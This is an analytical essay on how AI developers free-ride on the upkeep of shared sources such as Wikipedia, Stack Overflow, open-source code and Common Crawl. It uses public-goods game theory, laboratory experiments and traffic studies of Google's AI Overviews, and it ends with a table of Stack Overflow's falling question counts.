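# Free-riding among AI developers on the human-curated sources they all train on

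## The sources AI developers share and who keeps them going

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text and code that people wrote. Much of the most useful material is in a few collections that anyone may copy, including Wikipedia, the programming site Stack Overflow and the many software projects that publish their code. Such a collection is a human-curated data commons, which people write, check and maintain together and others may reuse. The companies and institutes that train large models (AI developers, or labs) train on largely the same collections.

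Keeping these collections accurate and online takes volunteer hours, moderation, servers and staff. Every lab gains when this upkeep continues, and gains more when others provide it. A lab that benefits from a shared good while leaving its upkeep to others is free-riding, and it can free-ride on its competitors as well as on the volunteers.

Labs use the collections for training and for retrieval. In training, a lab copies a source and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the copied text well. The lab can keep using the finished model even if the source later shuts down. In retrieval, the system fetches a page when someone asks a question and gives the text to the model to use in its answer. A question about last night's election needs retrieval because the model's training ended before the vote. Both uses depend on crawlers,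 programs that download web pages automatically. Retrieval needs a source to be up to date when someone asks a question, whereas training needs it to be in good shape when the lab copies it, and again when the lab trains its next model.

### Who makes them and who pays

Four sources come up again and again in accounts of how labs train. They differ a great deal in who stands behind them.

| Source | Who makes it | Who owns or hosts it | Terms of reuse | Who pays |
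|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and its sister projects | Volunteer editors | The Wikimedia Foundation, a US nonprofit | Mostly free for any purpose, with credit and the same licence on adaptations | Mainly readers, in small donations |
| Stack Overflow | Programmers who answer each other's questions unpaid | A company, which the investor Prosus bought in 2021 | Free for any purpose, with credit and the same licence on adaptations | The company, from advertising, business software and data licences |
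| Open-source software | Volunteers and companies' paid engineers | Thousands of separate projects, many of them on Microsoft's GitHub | From almost no conditions to a duty to share changes | Employers and donors, and for some projects hardly anyone |
| Common Crawl | A crawler, copying pages that other people wrote | A US nonprofit, on Amazon's servers | Free to download; the pages' authors keep their copyright | Mainly one family foundation |

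Wikipedia's sister projects include Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and sound, and Wikidata, a database of facts. Wikipedia's licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, lets anyone copy the text, even for profit, if they give credit and release any adaptation on the same terms. The projects' money comes from a very large number of people. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, counts 575,403 individual supporters, who gave 18.5 million euros in donations and another 6.9 million in contributions in 2025. The chapter passed 10.7 million euros to the Wikimedia Foundation. Wikimedia Enterprise, a service sold to heavy commercial users, brings in about 4% of the Foundation's revenue.

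Stack Overflow also relies on volunteers, but a company owns and runs it. Programmers answer questions for free, and the share-alike licence lets anyone copy their answers. The company keeps the income and can decide who gets convenient access to the whole database.

Open-source software has no single owner, and nobody is specifically responsible for funding it. The standard example is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) note in *Mining the commons* that it received roughly $2,000 a year in donations until 2014, when a serious flaw known as Heartbleed was discovered. A short burst of emergency funding followed. Some of the world's richest companies had depended on the library throughout, so technology firms were free-riding well before today's chatbots.

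Common Crawl fits the definition of a human-curated commons least well, since a program gathers its pages and no community checks them, but it matters here because so many labs rely on it. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, and it has about 18 staff. Its latest crawl, from November 2026, holds 2.2 billion pages, only a sample of the web. OpenAI drew more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 from a filtered version of the archive. The Atlantic's investigation, as excerpted in beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*, also lists Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as users.

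Common Crawl's accounts give a rough idea of what labs pay when nobody obliges them to. *Financing Common Crawl*, an analysis of the nonprofit's tax filings, found that Elbaz gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and that the only other donor, Microsoft, gave $155,000. OpenAI and Anthropic donated $250,000 each in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Together that is about what the nonprofit had received in two average years before, but it is very little for companies that can spend tens of millions on a single training run. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the AI companies' donations are a small fraction of what the organisation needs. Amazon also hosts the archive free of charge.

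### Content and upkeep

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay, as with a cinema. A public good, such as street lighting, is neither rival nor easily excludable. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, is excludable but not rival.

The text of a Wikipedia article is close to a pure public good, because any number of people can read it and any number of models can train on it without using it up, and its licence excludes no one. But the servers that host it can handle only so many requests at once, and an editor who spends an hour removing a hoax cannot spend that hour on another article. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) quotes what the Wikimedia Foundation said when crawlers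 began to strain its servers: "Our content is free," but "our infrastructure is not." In one annual tax return, the Foundation listed $85.8 million under technology, a category that includes servers and electricity.

Noroozian and colleagues, a group convened by the European Commission's research centre, compare the labs' behaviour to the tragedy of the commons, in which a few users exhaust a pool that belongs to everyone. The comparison fits the upkeep of the sources but not their text, because copying an article doesn't use it up. The supply of new edits, answers and repairs can run down, as can the machines that deliver them. Noroozian and colleagues therefore define the digital commons as the collections plus the communities that maintain them, and name undersupply as the first risk.

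The two layers also differ in what an owner can sell. Nobody can charge for Wikipedia's text, but the Wikimedia Foundation can charge for a fast and reliable feed of it, which makes the feed a club good. Stack Overflow's owner can require a contract for access to its whole database.

Some sources are shorter of upkeep than others, and Wikipedia is not the neediest. Its Foundation had record revenue in the year to June 2025, according to *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper. In December 2026 a donation appeal to British readers, which cited rising hardware costs, set off complaints on social media about the Foundation's $328 million in assets (IBTimes UK, *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves*, 2026). The critics have a point about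 the servers, which are in no danger of shutting down, but the money does not produce articles, and Wikipedia depends on volunteers for those.

### Readers who never edit, and labs that never pay

Wikipedia has had free riders since it began. The great majority of readers never edit or donate, and for years economists puzzled over why anyone wrote the articles at all. In practice, these readers did little harm, because serving one more reader costs almost nothing, a small minority of enthusiasts can write an encyclopedia, and any reader might one day join them.

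Free-riding among AI labs differs from free-riding among readers. There are few labs, each is rich enough to pay a noticeable share of the upkeep, and their automated requests cost much more to serve than a person's visits. The labs are also competitors. A reader who donates ten dollars does not mind that other readers benefit, but a lab that pays for better Wikipedia articles also improves its rivals' training data.

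### The exchange with search engines

Before chatbots, Google was the heaviest commercial user of Wikipedia, and it gave something back, mostly unintentionally. The fullest account of how this worked is *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper for the Swiss Wikimedia chapter. Tarkowski works at Open Future, a European think tank, and Valdelli works at the chapter. In their "knowledge loop", content flows out of Wikipedia to whoever uses it, and readers, new content or money flow back.

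Google search and Wikipedia supported each other. Google ranked Wikipedia's articles near the top of its results, above sites that had copied their text. Some of the people who clicked through fixed a mistake and became editors. Many more saw the fundraising banner, and a few gave. Better articles in turn improved Google's results. Google also donated over $10 million before it became a paying customer, but it could have stopped these gifts at any time.

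No one had negotiated the loop between Google and Wikipedia. When Google started to show Wikipedia's facts directly on its results page in 2012, fewer people needed to click, and Wikipedia had no agreement to point to. Tarkowski and Valdelli conclude that a loop that forms by itself can also break down by itself. They add that a similar loop with social media never really formed, because those platforms try to keep their users rather than send them elsewhere. Wikipedia also relies on the journalism and research that its articles cite, and AI puts pressure on those as well.

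An AI answer can stop readers from contributing to its sources altogether. Someone who asks a chatbot about the Peace of Westphalia gets a paragraph that may owe most of its substance to Wikipedia, but never opens the article and so never sees the edit button or the donation banner. Training on a source sends nobody back to it, because the source is absorbed into the model's parameters. Retrieving a source to answer a question could send people back, if the answer names the page and the person follows the link. White's essay on open licensing, *Wait, not like that*, complains that most AI companies don't point readers to the source. Search companies now show AI summaries alongside the links in their own results.

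Labs can therefore free-ride in a way that Google in its early years did not. Google did not pay for the articles either, but its use of them brought in people who would maintain them. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that nobody has tried to measure the loop's overall benefit to Wikimedia precisely. Some of the recent decline in visits also has other causes, such as younger people's taste for video.

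### Success or extraction

Whether any of this is wrong is a matter of sharp disagreement among people who all support open knowledge.

Some people think AI is fulfilling the hopes of open licensing's founders. The licences deliberately allow commercial reuse without asking permission. Tarkowski and Valdelli concede that, by the movement's original logic, models that carry Wikipedia's content to hundreds of millions of people should count as a success. Common Crawl argues for the same freedom in copyright law, on the principle that the right to read should include a right to mine text by machine.

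 Common Crawl accepts that copyright should still apply when a model reproduces somebody's protected work in its output.

Critics call AI companies' use of these sources extraction. Khattar and Kostakis, two researchers at Tallinn University of Technology, argue that scraping at this scale is lawful but breaks the bargain with volunteers, who cannot allow public uses of their work while refusing corporate ones. They also argue that donors have unknowingly subsidised private companies' training. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) describe two kinds of damage. In "extractive enclosure", AI firms treat shared knowledge as free raw material and lock up the best of it in exclusive deals. In "defensive enclosure", site owners respond with blocks, lawsuits and paywalls, a response that also shuts out researchers and archivists who did no harm.

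White takes a position between the two. White thinks nothing is lost if a child learns from ChatGPT, rather than Wikipedia, that carbon dioxide traps heat. But White thinks there is a loss if the companies starve the projects that produced the knowledge, and that the companies would also be hurting themselves, since "they are destroying their own food supply."

Whether AI developers have enough incentive to support Wikipedia is a separate question from whether training on it is fair. Even someone who thinks the licence is meant for exactly this kind of use has reason to worry if the articles go out of date. White blames the companies' neglect on managers who look only months ahead. That may be part of it, but a lab that planned years ahead would also hesitate, because whatever it spent on maintaining Wikipedia would help its competitors just as much.

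## Why each lab prefers that the others pay

Economists study this reluctance with a contribution game, in which every player decides how much to put into something that all of them will use. The simplest version has five equally large labs that train on one source, say Wikipedia. Each lab decides once, without knowing what the others will do, how much to spend on the source's upkeep. Every dollar improves the articles a little, and the improvement is worth 0.40 dollars to each lab, whoever paid. This figure, the return per lab, is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

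A lab that starts with *y* dollars and gives *g* of them ends up with

*y* − *g* + 0.40 × *G*

where *G* is the total that all five labs give. If the lab gives one more dollar, it loses that dollar and gets 0.40 back, so it is 0.60 worse off. The five labs together get 5 × 0.40 = 2 dollars from the same dollar. The table shows where this leads if each lab starts with 10 million dollars and gives either all of it or nothing.

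| What the labs do | A lab that gives ends with | A lab that keeps its money ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All five give | 20 million | – |
| Four give, one keeps | 16 million | 26 million |
| One gives, four keep | 4 million | 14 million |
| Nobody gives | – | 10 million |

Suppose the other four labs all give. The fifth ends with 20 million if it joins them and 26 million if it doesn't. If the other four give nothing, it ends with 4 million if it gives and 10 million if it doesn't. Either way, it has 6 million more if it keeps its money, so keeping it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Nobody therefore gives, and each lab ends with 10 million when it could have had 20 million. The same thing happens whenever each dollar given returns less than a dollar to each lab but more than a dollar to all the labs combined. For five equal labs, that means a return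 to each lab of between 20 cents and one dollar.

### How much upkeep would be enough

A person buying sandwiches stops when the next one is worth less to them than its price. This rule fails for a public good, because many users benefit from the same unit at once. *The pure theory of public expenditure* (Samuelson, 1954) shows that spending on a public good should continue until the next unit's total value to all users falls to its cost. Samuelson later credited the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

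The first dollars spent on upkeep fix the worst problems, and later dollars achieve less. If the return per lab instead stayed at 0.40, each extra dollar would return 2 dollars to the five labs together, and they should spend without limit. Suppose readers' donations already pay for 100 million dollars of upkeep a year, and the return per lab is 0.40 at that level and halves whenever total spending doubles. At 200 million, the return per lab is 0.20, so an extra dollar returns exactly one dollar to the five labs together. By Samuelson's rule, the labs should add 100 million a year between them.

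A lab that considers only its own return would not add anything, because an extra dollar returns a full dollar to that lab only if total upkeep falls to $40 million. Between $40 million and $200 million, every extra dollar would benefit the labs as a group, but no lab has a reason to provide it.

Even 200 million is too low for society as a whole, because the sum leaves out the returns to everyone else who uses the articles, including readers.

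### A lab large enough to pay alone

Real labs differ in size. A company that uses Wikipedia in a search engine, a voice assistant and a chatbot gets more from a better article than a company with only a chatbot. Suppose one of the five labs gets a return of $1.20 on each dollar and the other four still get $0.40. The large lab gains 20 cents on every dollar even if it pays the whole bill, so it pays. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged", because at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone.

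A privileged group gets some upkeep, but usually far too little. If returns fall as before, the large lab's return on an extra dollar drops from $1.20 to $1 as total spending rises from $100 million to $120 million, so the lab gives $20 million and stops. The total that satisfies Samuelson's rule is now $280 million, because the large lab's returns raise the combined return. The large lab supplies a ninth of the missing $180 million.

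The largest lab also gains the least. It spends 20 million on improvements worth about 21.9 million to it, a profit of 1.9 million, while each of the four smaller labs gets 7.3 million in value without paying. Olson described this as the small exploiting the great, and he doubted that the large member could bargain for a better deal. If it threatened to stop paying, the others need not believe it, because it would lose more than any of them by stopping.

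Google's early gifts to Wikimedia may be an example of a company funding upkeep because it gets back more than a dollar for each dollar it gives. But the gifts may also have earned Google goodwill, so they are weak evidence that the upkeep alone returned that much.

Five equal labs form what Olson called an intermediate group. No member would pay alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others pay. Olson thought such a group might or might not manage to fund a shared resource. He expected a very large group, such as Wikipedia's readers, to fail unless someone applied pressure or offered members a private reward. Wikipedia's survival on the work of volunteers and the money of small donors is well-known evidence against his prediction for large groups.

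### When a rival's gain is a loss

The game so far leaves out competition between labs. A simple way to include it is to have each lab count a fraction of its rivals' gains, say 15%, as its own loss. When one of five equal labs spends a dollar, its four rivals gain 4 × 0.40 = 1.60 dollars, and 15% of that is 0.24. The lab's own return falls from 0.40 to 0.16. The same subtraction lowers the large lab's return from 1.20 to 0.96, so it now loses four cents on each dollar and stops paying. It would stop at any fraction above 12.5%, so modest rivalry is enough to stop the one lab that made the group privileged.

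The effect is even larger for the smaller labs in that group. A small lab's rivals include the large one, so together they gain 2.40 dollars, and the small lab's own return falls to 0.04. It would hardly care whether the source improved, even if someone else paid.

Rivalry also weakens the case for a joint agreement. At 15%, if a binding contract makes each of five equal labs give a dollar, each lab gets back five returns of 0.16 dollars, or 0.80 dollars in total, so all five would be better off without the contract. They no longer face a dilemma in which everyone wants cooperation and nobody dares to start, because cooperation itself loses them money. The threshold above which this happens is again 12.5%.

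If the losses to rivals are real, the missing value has mostly gone to the labs' customers, who get better answers from every chatbot while no lab can charge more for them. Upkeep can then be worth much more to the public than it costs, even though the labs have no shared interest in paying for it. That would make an industry agreement hard to reach, and the argument for making labs pay would have to rest on the benefit to users.

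It is unclear how strong the rivalry is. The exclusive content deals that Macpherson and Tumadóttir complain about suggest that labs value having what their competitors lack. But labs also publish research and release software that competitors use, so they evidently tolerate some gains to rivals.

### When too little money achieves nothing

The analysis so far assumes that every dollar improves the source a little. But some shared goods are not supplied at all unless total contributions reach a minimum, called the provision point. An archive that cannot pay for its servers, for example, goes offline.

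Suppose a source needs 100 million dollars to survive, and its survival is worth 40 million to each of five labs. Together they value it at 200 million, twice its cost. If a lab expects the others to pay nothing, it would have to spend 100 million to save something worth 40 million to it, so it pays nothing either. If it expects each of the others to pay 20 million, its own 20 million decides whether the source survives. By not paying, the lab would save 20 million but lose a source worth 40 million to it, so it pays.

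"Nobody pays" and "each pays 20 million" are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no lab can do better by changing its own choice alone. A lab that expects the others to pay does best by paying too. But if the collection falls short, it may have spent 20 million on a source that closes anyway. If the money is lost in that case, paying makes sense only if the lab thinks the chance that all four others will pay is above one half. If it treats the four rivals' decisions as independent and thinks each rival equally likely to pay, it needs to be about 84% sure of each one. A pledge that takes effect only when enough others sign it would remove this risk.

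The labs could still quarrel over shares, because each would like to be one of those that pay nothing. Three labs can also save the source by paying about 33 million each while the other two pay nothing, and none of the three can gain by withdrawing.

Rivalry can eliminate the good outcome here as well. Suppose a lab values the source's survival at 40 million but counts 15% of its rivals' gains as a loss to itself, which subtracts 24 million. The remaining 16 million is less than its 20 million share of the cost, so it no longer wants to pay even if it fully trusts the others to do so.

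Wikipedia is probably nowhere near a provision point. With less upkeep its articles would go out of date one at a time, so the temptation to leave the work to others describes its situation better. Common Crawl is closer to one, because it needs a minimum of staff and storage to run its crawls at all. So is a software library that depends on one paid maintainer.

### Weakest links and best shots

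In all these games, only the total contribution counts, regardless of who provides it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that contributions can combine in other ways. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level that everyone gets. If each family on an island builds the stretch of sea wall along its own land, the wall protects the island only as well as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everybody will use the best one they find.

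These differences change the incentive even when the sums stay the same. Suppose each of the five labs maintains one software library, every lab's products use all five, and an attacker can get in through any one that is badly maintained. If every lab spends one more dollar, each gains two dollars, as in the original game when all five give. But if one lab holds back, its library stays weak and the other four dollars achieve nothing. That lab saves one dollar and loses two, so free-riding leaves it worse off. Each lab still has to trust the others to look after their own libraries.

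The incentive to wait is strongest for a best-shot good. Once one lab has paid for a good version, a second lab's money adds nothing, so each lab hopes another will pay first.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these models in a laboratory game in which players moved one after another. They found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, as the models predict. They suggested this as one reason people free-ride less in practice than the standard theory predicts.

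The sources that labs share differ along these lines:

| Source | How contributions combine | What follows for funding |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | They add up: each edit or donation improves the whole a little | Everyone is tempted to leave it to others |
| Common Crawl | Mostly best-shot: a second archive of the same pages adds little | One payer may carry nearly all of it |
| Stack Overflow | Best-shot for a single question, a sum across the site | One good answer is enough, but somebody has to write it each time |
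| Open-source libraries | Best-shot within a library, weakest-link across the libraries a product uses | The neglected library is the dangerous one |

Common Crawl fits the table well, since Gil Elbaz paid for nearly all of it for about fifteen years. Open-source software is the harder case. Many rich companies depended on the encryption library OpenSSL, but the weakest-link structure did not protect it. That structure gives a company a reason to act only when it has a particular link to look after, and no company was responsible for OpenSSL. It was a best-shot good, because any one of the companies could have paid for a competent engineer, and they all left it to someone else.

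### What happens when somebody else steps in

If labs give too little, a government or a foundation could make up the difference. The classic objection is that its money may replace what the labs would have given.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who divide their income between their own consumption and gifts to a public good. It proves that a small redistribution of wealth among the givers leaves the total given unchanged. If the government takes a dollar from one giver and hands it to another, the first gives a dollar less and the second gives a dollar more, so each consumes the same amount as before.

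The same reasoning applies to a tax that pays for the good directly. A giver who has contributed a dollar through her taxes can give a dollar less voluntarily and be back where she started, so public money crowds out private money dollar for dollar.

This result holds only if the redistribution is among people who were already giving and all of them still give afterwards. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) set out these limits in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed. A person who gives nothing cannot cut her gift when she is taxed, so money raised from her is not automatically cancelled.

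Without rivalry, the large lab from the earlier example adds 20 million dollars to the 100 million that already pays for upkeep. If a government charges that lab 10 million and spends the money on upkeep, the lab cuts its gift to 10 million and the total stays at 120 million. But if the government charges all five labs 20 million each, it raises 100 million. Even if the large lab then stops giving its 20 million, total upkeep rises from 120 million to 200 million.

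Crowding out can therefore never exceed what the labs were giving, and at present they give very little. If a public grant of 5 million dollars to Common Crawl in 2023 had led OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their gifts of 250,000 dollars each, the lost gifts would have equaled only a tenth of the grant. The objection is serious for sources with many willing donors, but minor for the labs' own gifts.

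Experiments and charities' accounts suggest that crowding out is real but often partial. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 economics undergraduates in groups of three. Each player had seven tokens per round to divide between a private account and a shared one. A purely selfish player should have put three tokens in the shared account, while the group would have earned most if everyone had put in six. In the taxed version, Andreoni took two tokens from each player for the shared account and let them choose how much more to add. Complete crowding out would have left total contributions, tax included, the same in both versions. They were 0.57 tokens per player higher with the tax, so the players had cancelled 71.5% of it. Andreoni attributes the difference to the private satisfaction people get from giving, which a tax doesn't replace.

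Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out, so the exact figure is not settled. Field estimates vary even more. Andreoni cites earlier studies of charitable giving that estimate crowding out at between 5% and 28%, but Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, found about 72% among more than 8,000 charities that received government grants, mostly because the charities put less effort into fundraising once they had a grant.

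Andreoni and Payne's finding matters more for Wikipedia than the theory about givers does. If a large payment from labs led the Wikimedia Foundation to run fewer donation banners, the foundation would lose some small donations, even if no reader had changed their mind about giving.

### Students with tokens

Economists have run the basic contribution game in the laboratory many times. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) used almost exactly the game at the start of this section. It put 112 students at the University of Zurich, none of them economists, in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the group earned 1.6 tokens for each one it invested, but the student who contributed it got back only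 0.4, which made giving nothing the dominant strategy.

Half of the rounds had a second stage. After seeing what the others had given, each student could spend tokens to reduce the earnings of anyone in the group. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of them. The computer shuffled the order of the other members' contributions on the screen, so nobody could build a reputation across rounds. A selfish player would never pay to punish, and if everyone knew that, the second stage should have made no difference.

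It made a very large difference. Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper, an earlier version of the same study, gives these averages, out of a possible 20 tokens:

| Groups | Punishment | Average gift over ten rounds | Average gift in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New partners every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same partners throughout | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
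| Same partners throughout | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, 75% of the students who kept changing partners gave nothing in the last round, as did 53% of those who stayed together. With punishment and fixed partners, 82.5% gave all 20 tokens in the last round. Students punished those who had given much less than the rest of the group, and the further below the average someone gave, the more punishment points they received. The percentages show how much students gave, not how much they earned, and both the punisher and the punished student lost tokens each time.

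The decline in giving without punishment is one of the most reliable findings in the field. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which players gave 40% to 60% of their tokens at the beginning. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traced the decline to people who are willing to give if others do, but want to give slightly less. When enough people do this, the average drops a little each round.

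### From undergraduates to companies

None of these experiments tested companies, and there are reasons to expect companies to behave either worse or better than the students did.

The students' early generosity is the finding least likely to carry over to labs. The students gave because they disliked taking advantage of strangers, and they had an average of only about 32 dollars at stake for two hours' work. A company has to convince its managers and investors that a payment of millions is justified. Labs' gifts to Common Crawl already look more like the students' smaller contributions in the last round than their generous ones in the first. The students also lost nothing when a groupmate did well, whereas a lab may lose customers when another lab does. Experiments without this rivalry probably understate how reluctant labs would be to pay.

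But the students sat at separate computers, could not talk, and never learned who their partners were. The large labs know each other by name, and their gifts often become public. They will also face the same decision every year with no known final round, so each has some reason to consider how the others will respond. Fehr and Gächter deliberately excluded these conditions from their design, so their results without punishment are a poor guide to what a few companies could achieve over many years.

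Punishment is the hardest part of the experiment to apply to AI labs. A lab cannot cut a competitor's earnings by 10%, as the students could. It can criticise a rival in public or stop contributing, but withdrawing also harms the labs that did pay. The students punished free riders even though it cost them money and could not benefit them later, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger. Executives get angry too, but it is far from obvious that they would spend company money to punish free riders.

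The students also knew exactly what a token would return, whereas labs don't know what they would get back from paying for upkeep. A manager who would rather not pay can always argue that the return is lower than supporters believe, and the supporters won't be able to prove otherwise.

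## How AI use affects readers, contributors and server costs

AI could harm the human-curated sources it trains on by drawing readers away, discouraging contributors, or raising server costs. Wikipedia's traffic records and Stack Overflow's question counts are public, so outsiders can measure much of this. It is harder to tell whether AI is the cause, because both sites were changing long before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

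### Wikipedia's shrinking audience

Human page views across all language editions of Wikipedia fell by 8% in 2025 and by an average of 11.7% in the first five months of 2026, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. May 2026 had 12.4 billion human views, the fewest in any month since Wikimedia began collecting the figures in 2015. A fall of 11.7% to that level would be a loss of about 1.6 billion views a month.

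Between 2022 and 2025, Google sent 22% fewer visitors, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in human traffic. The share of human traffic that came from search engines fell from 48% to 36%. This doesn't establish that AI answers caused the fall, because people who watch a video on a subject instead of searching Google also reduce search traffic. Marshall Miller, of the Wikimedia Foundation's product team, blames both generative AI and social media.

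The count of human readers also depends on how well Wikimedia detects bots that pose as people. When engineers improve the filter, it reclassifies some visits from human to automated, so readership seems to fall even if no readers have left. Undetected bots make readership look higher than it is. An analysis in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2026), excluded the known bots and still guessed that the real audience was smaller than the charts show. These errors make the exact size of the decline uncertain, but the separate fall in visits from Google makes it unlikely that a better filter explains all of it.

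Early studies found little effect of ChatGPT on Wikipedia readers. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found that visits to twelve language editions rose after ChatGPT's release, though perhaps more slowly in languages where people could use it. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a slight fall in views of some scientific topics in late 2024 but does not establish the cause. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, made a sharper comparison and found that articles similar to what ChatGPT would write lost views relative to less similar articles.

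### What Google's AI Overviews did to Wikipedia

AI Overviews are machine-written answers that Google shows above the ordinary links in its search results. Google made them a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but only began introducing them in the European Union in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to estimate how the summaries affected Wikipedia's traffic. They counted the visitors that search engines sent to the English and German versions of the same articles before and after May 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, whereas about 90% of the German edition's comes from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They then repeated the comparison with French.

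The method assumes that without AI Overviews, search traffic to both versions of an article would have changed by the same percentage. Any extra fall in English then counts as the effect of the summaries. The averages per article were:

| Edition | Monthly search visits, December 2023 to April 2024 | Monthly search visits, May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (499,927 articles also in German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
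| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (530,873 articles also in French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

The English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and the German ones 89.2%. The ratio is about 0.945, so English traffic was 5.45% lower than it would have been if it had followed the German. The French comparison gives 4.82%. A before-and-after comparison of the English articles alone would have attributed the whole 15.7% fall to AI Overviews, almost three times as much, although much of that fall also happened where Google had not yet introduced them.

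Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan translate the average of the two estimates into about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month. They think this understates the effect on searches that showed a summary, because the average includes readers in countries without AI Overviews, searches that triggered no summary, and people who used other search engines. If the whole effect fell on American readers, their visits from search would have dropped by about 13%. The true figure for Americans is probably somewhat lower, because Google extended the feature to other countries later in 2024. The estimate also leaves out any further articles that the lost visitors would have opened.

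The result passed several checks. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant effect when they tested a false start date of March 2024 for AI Overviews. A comparison with the Japanese edition gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, but they treat this only as support for the direction of the effect because the Japanese audience is so different.

The result is only moderately robust, however. The effect remains statistically distinguishable from zero only if other causes pushed the English and German editions apart after May by no more than 40% of the largest monthly shift before May. For French, the limit is 35%. The study also has only 13 months of data, so it cannot fully remove seasonal differences, such as American school holidays starting before German ones. A holiday effect should have faded by autumn, though, and English search traffic mostly stayed low until December.

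The estimated loss of 100 million visits is only about a sixteenth of the more recent drop of 1.6 billion monthly page views. The comparison is loose, because the estimate covers one edition of Wikipedia and the first eight months of a feature that has since reached more than 100 countries. Still, the best causal estimate so far accounts for a small part of Wikipedia's decline. The rest could come from the feature's later spread, chatbots, video or better bot detection, and nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed.

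### Google's defence

Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. It argues more broadly, according to eMarketer's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*, that total clicks from search to websites have held steady from year to year and that their quality has improved because fewer people click straight back. Google also calls the outside studies flawed and their samples isolated.

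Even if total clicks held steady, Wikipedia could have lost clicks to other sites. The quality of the lost clicks is more relevant, because if those visitors wanted one date and left at once, Wikipedia lost few potential editors or donors. But *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes an updated experiment that compared clicks from searches with and without summaries. The experiment found no measurable difference in how long people stayed, how often they left immediately or how often they returned to the search page. This counts against Google's claim about quality, but the experiment didn't measure edits or donations, which matter most to Wikipedia.

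Agarwal and Sen tested AI Overviews on about 1,000 individual users over two weeks. According to Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, the summaries cut clicks to publishers by 40%, and users rated their searches no better with them. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and wants competition authorities to act on the finding. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the effect may be larger than the one they found for Wikipedia because Agarwal and Sen's volunteers were unusually active and knowledgeable, or because other publishers are more exposed than Wikipedia.

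Data from ordinary browsing are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Pew Research Center found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of search pages with a summary and on 16% of pages without one. Searches that trigger a summary may be the ones that need only a quick answer, so the summary isn't necessarily the cause of the difference. Wikipedia lost visitors even though Pew found that it was among the three sites the summaries cited most, along with YouTube and Reddit.

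Reddit seems to have done better than Wikipedia. A study by Zhang and colleagues found more comments and more people commenting in Reddit communities after AI Overviews began to draw on them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who discuss the study, suspect that Reddit gained because it seldom ranked near the top of ordinary search results, so frequent citations brought it new attention, whereas Wikipedia already ranked there and had more to lose.

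### Stack Overflow's collapse

Stack Overflow's decline began earlier than Wikipedia's and has been far steeper. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from a public query of the site's database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
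| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

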